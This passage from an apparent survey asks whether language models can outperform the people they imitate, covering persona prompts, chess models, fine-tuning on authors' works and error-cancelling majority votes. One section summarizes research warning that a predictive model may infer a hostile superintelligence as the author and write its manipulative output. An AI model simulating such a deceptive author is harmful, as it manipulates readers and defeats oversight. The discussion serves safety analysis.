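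Byrnes considers two ways the models might store their discoveries. If they kept them in long prompts, they would have to work with large bodies of connected ideas that are absent from their parameters, which Byrnes thinks they do badly. If training updated their parameters instead, something would have to select which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seemed right would let errors accumulate over the centuries. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to depend on results, so the progress would no longer come from imitation.

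Another commenter replied that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too, and models that failed in the sealed world would be poor imitators. Byrnes answered with the example of a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who spend a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes expects the model to learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not the general process that would let it master a subject missing from its data.

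The commenter is probably right about a predictor that has unlimited computation and simulates people accurately, because predicting what a community of researchers will write over a century includes predicting what they discover. Byrnes's objection applies to real networks, whose parameters stay fixed while they generate text. One could test it by training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, giving it textbooks on the subject in its prompt, and asking for results the textbooks don't contain. The achievements of current commercial models are weaker evidence about imitation, because developers also train them on outcomes.

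### Inferring who wrote the text

Even a model that could do the work will produce it only if it treats someone capable of the work as the likely author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for a model that predicts the world well. It compares the process that collects training data to a camera, because the model learns only about what reaches the camera. A prompt can specify what the camera shows, but not what is actually there. For example, if the camera points at a vault, we can ask what happens next given that the camera shows a diamond, but we can't make the model assume that the vault contains one, since someone may have tampered with the camera. The paper calls a condition on what the camera shows an observation conditional.

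Similarly, when a prompt presents the first page of a brilliant paper, the model has to estimate what most probably produced that page. Their example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, its players were most likely exceptional humans, but in 2022 the players of a sufficiently strong game were almost certainly AI systems. The author the model infers from the same prompt therefore depends on what else exists in the world it has learned about.

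A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose humans write 90% of texts and reach the requested quality once in a million texts, while AIs write the other 10% and reach it once in ten thousand. The probability that an AI wrote a text of this quality is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{quality}) = \frac{0.1 \times 10^{-4}}{0.1 \times 10^{-4} + 0.9 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.92.$$

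A perfect predictor should therefore be about 92% sure that the author is an AI. If AIs wrote only 0.1% of texts, the figure would be 9%. Raising the standard can push it up again. With AIs back at 10% of texts, suppose humans meet a higher standard once in a billion texts and AIs once in a million. The probability of an AI author is then 99%. The effect of a standard depends on how much more often AIs meet it than humans do, so an extremely demanding request can still point to a human author if AIs succeed just as rarely.

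Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible sign of this inference in GPT-3.5. The model wrote an article about the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the beginning instead, the model gave a human name. It may have inferred an AI author from the text it had written, but the position of the question could also explain the different answers, and OpenAI's later training may have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI.

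An AI author might still write something excellent, but the user would no longer be getting a simulation of a very capable person. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about what kind of AI the model would predict. If the model predicts that a hostile superintelligence is the most likely source of a solution, it may write its best guess at what that system would say, including attempts to manipulate the reader. The guess could be dangerous even if the model is far less capable than the system it is simulating.

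Hubinger (2025) looked back on this work in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* and judged that models trained only to predict have stayed predictors even as developers have made them much larger. Hubinger still expects the characters they simulate to change as models improve. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards good performance favours other characters. The same training may favour that character once models are capable enough to play it better.

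### Texts that only claim to be excellent

The 92% calculation assumes that the text really has the requested quality, but a prompt usually contains only a claim that it does. In an example from an online forum, the prompt is an announcement of an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had no known proof at the time. The suggestion was that a model might continue with a valid proof even if no human in its training data could have found one.

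A document with such an opening may contain a valid proof, but mistaken proofs, hoaxes and stories can begin the same way. Suppose one document in a trillion has this opening and a correct proof, while one in a hundred million has this opening and something else. The chance that the opening leads to a correct proof is then about one in 10,000. A perfect predictor would nearly always write something other than a correct proof, even if it could write one.

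Hubinger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they asked GPT-3.5 to continue the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. The model wrote that the problem had no single solution, as an article with that title probably would have. When they labelled the article as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research organization, the model wrote an introduction to what was supposed to be a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that they still couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. The label may only have made the introduction more confident.

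More evidence in the prompt can help. One proposal for a supposed textbook on alignment is to add detailed reviews, news reports, cryptographically signed endorsements and evidence that the book was not published on April Fools' Day. If such endorsements were 100,000 times as common for correct proofs as for false ones, the odds in the Riemann example would rise from one in 10,000 to ten to one in favour. Developers could also label every training document with its date and web address, so that a user could specify a source with high standards.

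However, adding a collection of improbable evidence may make the prompt look like something written to get a remarkable answer, and the model might then continue the prompt instead of answering it. Adding a future date can also fail. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present even when its instructions gave a later date. Another version often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they were dated after 2022, although it sometimes accepted the same article when it was dated 2100. The model may therefore predict what someone today would write while pretending to be in the future, and that person would be no more capable than people are today.

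### Keeping the author human

Hubinger and colleagues propose several ways to avoid predicting a dangerous AI, and give objections to each.

| Proposal | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers can take this form, and the checking system may have flaws |
| Describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for example after a nuclear war | A powerful AI may already exist and have faked the evidence |
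| Train on older text and predict only the past | The model has less data and can answer fewer questions |
| Describe a world where developers build AI safely | The user needs to know which methods are safe |
| Ask the model what prompt to use | An AI may also be the inferred author of that answer |
| Divide the work among many short, separate simulations | Each simulation may add another chance of a dangerous author, and some research has to build on earlier results |
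| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants |

Because evidence can be faked, a prompt can't safely describe a scenario that is too unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and can fake anything the prompt describes. If the described events have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening naturally, deception is 100 times as likely as the events being real. Adding more unlikely events to rule out AI would then make deception even more likely by comparison.

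For the same reason, a user can't safely extend a simulated research project by feeding each result into the next prompt. A year's worth of research is even harder to attribute to human effort when it appears overnight than when it appears after a year. Separate simulations avoid this problem, but if each has an independent probability $p$ of producing a deceptive author, the first such author will appear after about $1/p$ simulations on average.

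At best, these proposals extend safe requests up to what the most capable conceivable human or group of humans could do. Hubinger and colleagues think that if a request goes beyond that, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author. This limits what can be requested safely, but a model might still be able to produce more capable work. Safe requests could also go beyond existing human work, since the imagined group could be unusually talented and spend many years on a problem that nobody has yet solved.

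### Asking for slightly more each time

Hubinger and colleagues recommend never asking for more ability than the model has. They propose writing a list of requests for steadily less likely achievements, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves. In mathematics, the list might begin with a good student's solution and continue through a published paper to a prizewinning result. If the model does its best work when asked for the published paper, asking for the prizewinning result would not improve the answer, but it could raise the probability of an AI author, as the higher standard did in the calculation above.

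The procedure requires a reliable measure of quality. Chess results provide one, but experts may be unable to judge a new theory better than their own. Answers can also stop improving before the model reaches the limit of its ability, because a more ambitious request may look more like a hoax. A user could check for this by requesting the same achievement with more evidence that the text is genuine. If the answers then improve, the earlier prompt did not elicit the model's full ability.

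## Prompting or fine-tuning a model to write as an expert

The easiest way to ask a model for expert work is to say in the prompt that the author is an expert. A more thorough way is to fine-tune the model on one expert's writing, so that it continues text as that person by default. Either method can affect the model's manner and its ability, which are easy to confuse. Manner is how a person writes or plays, including their vocabulary, habits and typical mistakes. Readers are judging manner when they say that a passage sounds like Margaret Atwood. Ability is how often a person is right, wins or writes something good, and it can be measured by an exam with an answer key.

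A chess model can play well and still predict human moves poorly. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) took a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, left its weights unchanged and added layers that take a written description of the game as input, such as the players' ratings and the opening. Over 25,000 positions, the original network's first choice matched the human player's move 39% of the time, and the version with a prompt matched it 56% of the time. The original predicts people badly because its training rewarded strong moves whether or not people tend to play them. Changing the rating in the prompt shifted UniMaia's move probabilities fairly smoothly, but Siu and Istead did not have it play any games. Their results show that a prompt can control the model's style of play, but they leave open whether a higher rating made it stronger.

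### Telling an assistant that it is an expert

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six post-trained models with twelve personas, eight of them experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing. They wrote each persona in long, short and minimal versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the minimal expert persona and 66.3% with the long one.

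Expert personas gave mixed results on open-ended answers. Hu and colleagues tested them on MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories. Another language model rates each answer out of ten. With long expert personas, ratings rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They also rose for writing and roleplay, but fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities, and 0.10 for mathematics. Each category has only ten questions, so the smallest of these changes mean little.

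Two examples show how the personas affected the answers. Asked to draft an email requesting feedback from a supervisor, a model with the writing persona added a subject line, a polite opening and a numbered list of points to comment on. This improved the format, which was most of what the judge had to assess, and the rating rose from 7 to 9. Another question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, Mistral-7B noted that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3 and answered 35/36. With the mathematics expert persona, it counted cases in what looked like mathematical working, but found nine outcomes below 3 and gave the wrong answer. Its rating fell from 9 to 1.5.

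Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. The models with the most training in obeying system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, lost the most accuracy on MMLU, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In two models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, however, every persona raised ratings for reasoning, coding and science. The expert in the right subject did no better than a random persona, so the claim of expertise wasn't what helped. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt led these models to reason more.

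They then built a system that uses an expert persona only where it helps. The model answers practice questions with and without the persona and compares the two answers. A small gate learns from these comparisons when to switch the persona's behaviour on. The system maintained accuracy on MMLU and improved ratings of open-ended answers, which is what we would expect if personas mostly change presentation.

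A larger set of open-ended questions shows that change in more detail. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to corporate lawyer, in six fields. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a generic instruction that it was an expert in the field, and with a specialist role that software matched to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the anonymized answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, three of which appear here with the overall average.

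| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Best-fitting specialist | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

The gain in depth and the loss of clarity nearly cancel out, so the overall averages are almost equal. The specialist role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain (4.403 against 4.376), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation (4.319 against 4.435). Answers given in the specialist role were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. No human specialists checked the answers, so the higher score for depth may partly reflect how expert they looked to another language model. Accuracy, the score closest to a measure of ability, didn't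 rise with either kind of role.

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, measured only the accuracy of six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson or a young child generally lowered accuracy. This makes sense if the models were already doing about as well as they could. A persona could then stop a model from using what it knows, much as a low rating does in the chess model that Jiao and colleagues studied, but it couldn't improve the model's answers.

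### Why a base model may gain more

Suppose a network answers 90% of some questions correctly when it predicts an expert and 40% when it predicts an ordinary forum user. If $p$ is the probability it gives to the author being an expert, its expected accuracy is

$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.$$

A base model given only the question might start with $p = 0.1$, which gives an accuracy of 45%. If a label in the prompt raises $p$ to 0.8, accuracy rises to 80%. In an assistant, post-training has already made a knowledgeable author the default, so $p$ might start at 0.95. Raising it to 0.97 increases accuracy only from 87.5% to 88.5%. No label can raise either model's accuracy above 90%.

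Karvonen's skill vector behaved this way, adding little in normal chess games and much more after random moves had made the players look weak. The calculation also leaves out side effects. If a persona disturbs recall, as it seems to in the MMLU results, it harms an assistant's answers with almost no gain to offset the harm.

The three persona studies used only post-trained models, so they don't test the prediction about base models. A direct test would give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it, with and without an expert label. The label would need a different form for each model, because an instruction such as "you are an expert" seldom comes before expert writing on the internet. A base model would probably respond better to a byline, a journal title or something else that appears with real experts' writing.

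### Champions' names in chess headers

Chess game records already carry such marks. PGN, the text format usually used to store games, lists the players' names, their ratings and the result before the moves. A model trained on many of these files can learn how names and ratings correlate with the quality of the moves.

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tried different game headers on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions but not to chat. This makes it closer to a base model than most assistants are. One header described a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. The other described an ordinary tournament game between "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612. The model played against weakened versions of Stockfish at temperature zero,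 and Acher estimated its rating from the results, counting a game as lost if the model made an illegal move. The estimate was 1742 with the championship header and 1752 with the ordinary tournament header, which Acher used in 99 games. Raising the temperature to 0.8 made a much larger difference, lowering the rating to 1519.

By the Elo formula, a player rated 1742 can expect to score about one point in 720 games against a player rated 2885, so Carlsen's name and rating didn't produce anything like Carlsen's play. But because both headers describe elite players, the comparison shows only that the effect of the rating had levelled off by about 2600. A header with two players rated 1200 might still have made the model play worse.

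Both headers also gave the result as 1-0, a win for White. In 49 games the model wrote "1-0" instead of a move, nearly always when it was playing Black. Acher suggests that it may have been resigning, since Black was usually losing badly in these games. But the header had already given that result, so a model predicting the text of a finished game would be likely to write it eventually.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the same model a header with Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Carlsen as Black, rated 2800. Carlini thought the names and ratings mattered little but did not test this. In one game White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king forward on the second move. The model, playing under Carlsen's name, replied with the same terrible move. Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once played this opening against each other,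 and people often answer a Bongcloud jokingly, so the model's bad move was quite possibly a good imitation of how a person would reply.

The moves of a game can also affect a model's play more than any information about the players in the header. Carlini used software to find strange but legal sequences of moves that led to the same positions as real games. After these sequences, the model solved only about half as many puzzles as it did after the real ones. It may have predicted weak moves because the earlier ones looked like a beginner's, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

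A header adds little information if nearly all the games in the training data are by good players. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper saying that GPT-4's pretraining data included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI hasn't published what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on. If its data was similar, a normal-looking game would imply fairly strong players even without a champion's name, so Acher's two headers could have added little information.

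Acher also tested the chat version of GPT-4, telling it that it was a top international grandmaster. Over 94 games against Stockfish, it performed at a rating of about 1300, and 32% of the games contained an illegal move. Even allowing for differences between rating scales, this is far below the weakest players in its pretraining games. Acher attributes the weak play mostly to chat training. However, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models and received the moves in different formats, and Acher did little to vary the grandmaster role, so we can't say whether the role helped or hurt. Willison describes later experiments in which chess prompts worked much better with three worked examples. Another method was to have the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Both methods concern how the model receives the game, and they suggest that a chat model can have more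 chess ability than a grandmaster role brings out.

Chess models differ widely in how much they respond to a rating in their input. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested a language model trained on games and chess writing, and found that changing the rating in the prompt made only minor differences to its move scores. The model may have learned an average way of playing and largely ignored the rating. Allie, which represents a rating by mixing a weak and a strong vector, does respond, but its playing strength levels off too early as the rating rises. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Allie and several variants played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. When the rating input was 2500 and Allie always chose its most probable move, it performed at 2260, 240 points below the input, against opponents rated around 2500. It fell short even though 2500 was well within the range of its training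 set, which had 91 million games sampled so that each band of ratings was about equally common.

Allie closed the gap with search, which means looking ahead at possible continuations before moving. It explored 50 per move on average, and more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer. It compared them using its own estimate of who would win, which it had also learned from human games. With search, it performed at 2528 against the same class of opponent, compared with 2136 for a version that sampled moves in the usual way, with the rating set to match the opponent's.

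These two versions of Allie show that how often a model matches human moves can reveal little about its strength. The version without search chose the human player's move 55.7% of the time and the version with search did so 55.9% of the time, even though their ratings differed by nearly 400 points. Search did improve the match for players rated 2300 and above. It also follows that the rating label wasn't limiting Allie's strength. Allie couldn't find moves at the labeled level in a single pass through the network, but it could with more computation during play.

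### Fine-tuning on one person's work

A prompt can hold only a small part of what an expert has written, and it leaves the model's other habits in place. Fine-tuning on the expert's collected works changes the model's parameters. In an early attempt, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without selecting the best. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

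Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. If the experts either recognized Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognized it in about 39% of cases. Another 302 participants, who were readers of philosophy blogs, did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants were close to chance. These results concern only manner, because participants judged who had written an answer, not whether it was good philosophy.

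Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, assessed style and quality separately. They chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, and recruited 28 writers who had or were working towards an MFA in creative writing at leading American programmes. For each author, three of these writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, with no time limit and for $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same assignment, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

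The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o then described the content of each passage, and the copy learned to write the original passage from its description. The researchers excluded the passages that the human writers had to emulate from this training. Each copy then wrote one new passage, which shared little wording with the original.

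The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Each time, they saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. They also saw the author's original passage when judging style, but not when judging quality. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. When readers choose between two passages, the ratio divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, so it equals the square of the odds of picking the AI passage. A ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. In the table below, the percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

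| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

With prompting alone, trained writers clearly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, even though the models were given 20 samples and a careful description. Fine-tuning reversed this preference, but it improved style more than quality, and trained writers preferred the AI passages for quality only by a modest margin. General readers favoured the AI passages by more, but they agreed with each other much less than the trained writers did, so their judgements of any particular passage are less stable.

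One effect of fine-tuning was to remove the habits of an assistant. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers tended to reject the prompted passages that looked most like AI writing, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés had no significant role. The amount of an author's text used for fine-tuning made no visible difference to the results. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have drawn out an existing ability more than it taught the model to write. GPT-4o's pretraining data presumably included a great deal of good fiction, and a few books' worth of examples was enough to stop it writing like a chatbot.

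The study's design limits how far the result generalizes. The prompted and fine-tuned conditions used different sets of authors and models, though the human passages for the 30 living authors appear in both. In a separate analysis, the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 21 of the 30 authors by a statistically reliable margin. But each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the result for any one author shows that many readers liked that passage, and a second one might have done worse. The passages were also short, and the assignment specified what should happen in them, so the study did not test whether a model can plan a novel or come up with an idea worth one.

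### Whether any model passed its expert

The human writers in this study were talented people imitating someone else. The fine-tuned models beat them at sounding like Han Kang or Rushdie and, by a smaller margin, at writing well. That doesn't show that the models write better than Han Kang or Rushdie themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers the original passage for every assignment as a guide to the author's style, but never had them judge it against the model's passage. Including the original in the quality comparison would have tested whether the model had reached the author's level on that assignment. Unpublished passages would make the test fairer, since some readers might recognize a published one.

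The Dennett study compared the model with Dennett himself, and on two of the ten questions the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than his. But they were looking for the answer Dennett was most likely to have given, and an imitation can be more typical of a person than what the person actually says on a given day. The model also had four answers to each question to Dennett's one, which gave it more chances to produce the most popular answer.

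In measured ability, Allie with search comes closest to matching experts, with a rating of 2528 against opponents rated around 2500. The paper calls this grandmaster strength, which is generous because the games were fast ones on Lichess, where ratings tend to run higher than the international ratings used for the grandmaster title. Allie also matched a general level of play rather than a particular player's. Its training data included games by stronger players, so it stayed below its ability ceiling.

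None of these experiments shows a model doing better than the expert it imitates. One reason to expect this when fine-tuning on a single author is that the training pushes the model towards the author's own choice of words. If the model fit the author's books perfectly, its writing would be as good as the books on average, but no better. However, the author has revised those books and thrown away failed attempts, so a model that matched their quality in every draft would write better first drafts than the author does, though nothing better than the author's published work.

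## Beating every source by cancelling out their errors

A model trained on many people's work can do better than each of them without finding anything they all missed. Suppose a thousand weak chess players consider the same position. Some find the best move and the rest make various mistakes, so the best move may be the most common one even if most players miss it. Beating the sources because their errors cancel out is called skill denoising. Tom Cunningham's essay *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists noise first among five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues worked out the mathematics of skill denoising and tested it in chess.

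### Why a perfect imitator only scores the average

Zhang and colleagues begin by proving that imitation alone isn't enough. They assume $k$ sources, each equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. A model that fits this data perfectly gives every answer its average probability across the sources:

$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Average reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the sources' rewards:

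$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i).$$

At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates several sources can't outperform the best of them, because its performance is the average of theirs (Proposition 1). If three players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, a perfect imitator of all three finds it in 60%. The proof assumes that the sources are equally likely in every situation, so it doesn't apply if people write more often about the subjects they know best.

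### How a low temperature works as a vote

Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of two blunders 30% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it always plays its most probable move, which here is the best one.

Now suppose one of the blunders is more tempting. Players still find the best move 40% of the time, but they make the tempting blunder 45% of the time and the other blunder 15% of the time. The players are no worse than before, and neither is the imitator at temperature 1. But at a low temperature, the imitator makes the tempting blunder every time.

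| Temperature | Best move, blunders at 30% and 30% | Best move, blunders at 45% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator does slightly better than the players even in the second case, because it makes the rarer blunder less often. As the temperature falls further, it makes the tempting blunder more and more often, until it does so most of the time.

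Proposition 2 gives the general condition. Let $\hat{f}_{\max}$ be the model when it always chooses its most probable answer. The model beats the best source at every temperature below some threshold if and only if $\hat{f}_{\max}$ beats the best source. Choosing the most probable answer amounts to a vote in which each source splits its vote among the moves according to how often it would play them. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more support than any other, as with the 40% in the example.

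The vote can remove differences between players as well as each player's inconsistency. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, but the first makes blunder A the other 60% of the time and the second makes blunder B. A model of either player alone would blunder every time at a low temperature. A model of both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%, so at a low temperature it always plays the best move.

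If errors are completely random, the vote can produce good play even from terrible players. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a single player who chooses a random move with probability $\rho$ and the best move otherwise. With 30 legal moves and $\rho = 0.9$, the player chooses the best move 13% of the time and each other move 3% of the time. A model of this player would play perfectly at a low temperature.

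They also prove that a model can beat every source when the sources are specialists who each play perfectly in one kind of position and randomly in all others. With 100 specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move gets 4.3% of the vote and every other move gets 3.3%, so the one player who knows the position decides the vote. But this result is fragile, because if just five of the other 99 players always make the same mistake, that mistake gets about 8% and wins.

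### Chess models that outplay their training data

Besides ChessFormer 1000, Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, named after their rating caps. They tested all three 50-million-parameter networks at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. These two passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap. These ratings are approximate. The paper also gives ChessFormer 1000's rating as about 1450, and the ratings it reports for the Stockfish opponents have margins of error of 45 points or more.

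The vote is partly hypothetical, because many middlegame positions occur only once in the data, so no group of players has voted on them. The network must estimate how players like those in its data would divide their votes in a new position, and its success suggests that it does this reasonably well.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same network at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points per move on average. The gains came mainly from a small share of positions, and in some of these they were more than five points. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for most of the game and then making one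 serious blunder.

The low temperature did not make the network accurate in general. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 29.6% of positions, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. When it chose a different move, that move was often nearly as good.

### Why the third model did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training data was less diverse. In their account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who does the same. A vote among players rated 1500 can cancel out their random mistakes, but it can't supply the knowledge they lack and stronger players have.

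They measured diversity with normalized entropy,

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. They calculated it for positions with more than 100 recorded moves in a sample of a million games from each dataset. The average fell as the rating cap rose, which is what their explanation predicts.

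This measure covers mostly openings and endgames, and it doesn't show whether players make the same mistakes. With only three legal moves, the two blunder examples above have nearly the same normalized entropy (0.99 and 0.92), but the vote scores 100% in one and 0% in the other. Low entropy may also just mean that players make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

Another study, *Otter* (Kumar, 2026), provides some weak evidence that includes middlegames. Kumar trained a network to predict human moves in 11 rating bands. The network's first choice matched the human's move 55.2% of the time overall and 57.4% for players rated 1900 to 1999, the highest of any band. So stronger players seem a little more predictable, although accuracy was lower for players rated 2000 and above.

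A simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play better than around 1500, where all three ChessFormers ended up. In *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), Badanin's chess model played 200 games each against ChessFormer 1500 and Karvonen's larger network, which has about 50 million parameters, like ChessFormer 1500, but also trained on games by stronger players. All the models always played their most probable legal move. Badanin's model was 363 Elo points stronger than ChessFormer 1500 but only 166 points stronger than Karvonen's network, so Karvonen's is probably about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why ChessFormer 1500 didn't play better, though the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

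Denoising seems to help less at the top of the human range. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, the chess model Allie played 124 rating points stronger against opponents rated around 2500 when it always chose the most probable move instead of sampling, but it still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400.

### Sources whose errors really are independent

Human players share many of their mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many. Abreu and colleagues tested denoising on artificial sources whose errors they could control. They took a large network of facts about people, countries and other things, and replaced all the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the answers. Each source had the correct version of a random 20% of the facts and a false version of each of the rest, with the wrong person, country or other item of the same type. The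 researchers then generated ten million short paragraphs stating the sources' versions of the facts, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on them.

With 100 sources, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, four times the score of any single source. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the sources' 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts.

The number of sources matters because each one repeats its own mistakes. If there are only five and their wrong answers never coincide, there is a 26% chance that two or more know a given fact, which makes the vote correct, and a 41% chance that exactly one does, which leaves a five-way tie. The vote would be right about 34% of the time. With 100 sources, about 20 agree on the correct answer while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

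Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in a simpler simulation. Five sources each used a distorted version of the correct rule to sort random points into ten classes. A model trained on their answers beat the best source when the distortions were large enough and the temperature was low.

Abreu and colleagues warn that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote won't reliably beat its sources. One part of Badanin's project shows the difference between random and shared errors. A large language model wrote descriptions of how people played their chess games, and a much smaller model learned to imitate it. Always choosing the most probable words removed the random variation from the smaller model's descriptions, which then agreed with the larger model's even better than two of the larger model's own attempts agreed with each other. But 4.5% of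 the smaller model's descriptions contradicted the game, for instance by mentioning a sacrifice that never happened, which was about the same rate as the larger model's. The rate fell to 0.5% only after Badanin removed sets containing a contradicted description from the training data and retrained the model.

### Voting over a model's own answers

The same principle is behind a common way of getting better answers from a language model. In self-consistency, a user samples several solutions to the same problem and takes the most common final answer. With $N$ samples that end in answers $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the chosen answer is

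$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise.

Voting on the final answer can give a different result from sampling once at a low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable token at each step. Suppose a model has ten ways of reaching the right answer to a problem, each with a 5% probability, and one wrong solution with a 20% probability. Sampling at a low temperature might produce the wrong solution because it is the most probable one. A vote favours the right answer because its total probability is 50%.

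In one of the best-known results, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B correctly answered 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test when it wrote one solution to each, and 74.4% when it wrote 40 and the most common answer was chosen. The right answer can win without a majority. If it comes up 30% of the time, it wins as long as the wrong answers are scattered enough that none comes up as often. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that voting doesn't help if the solutions' errors are perfectly correlated, and helps most if they are independent.

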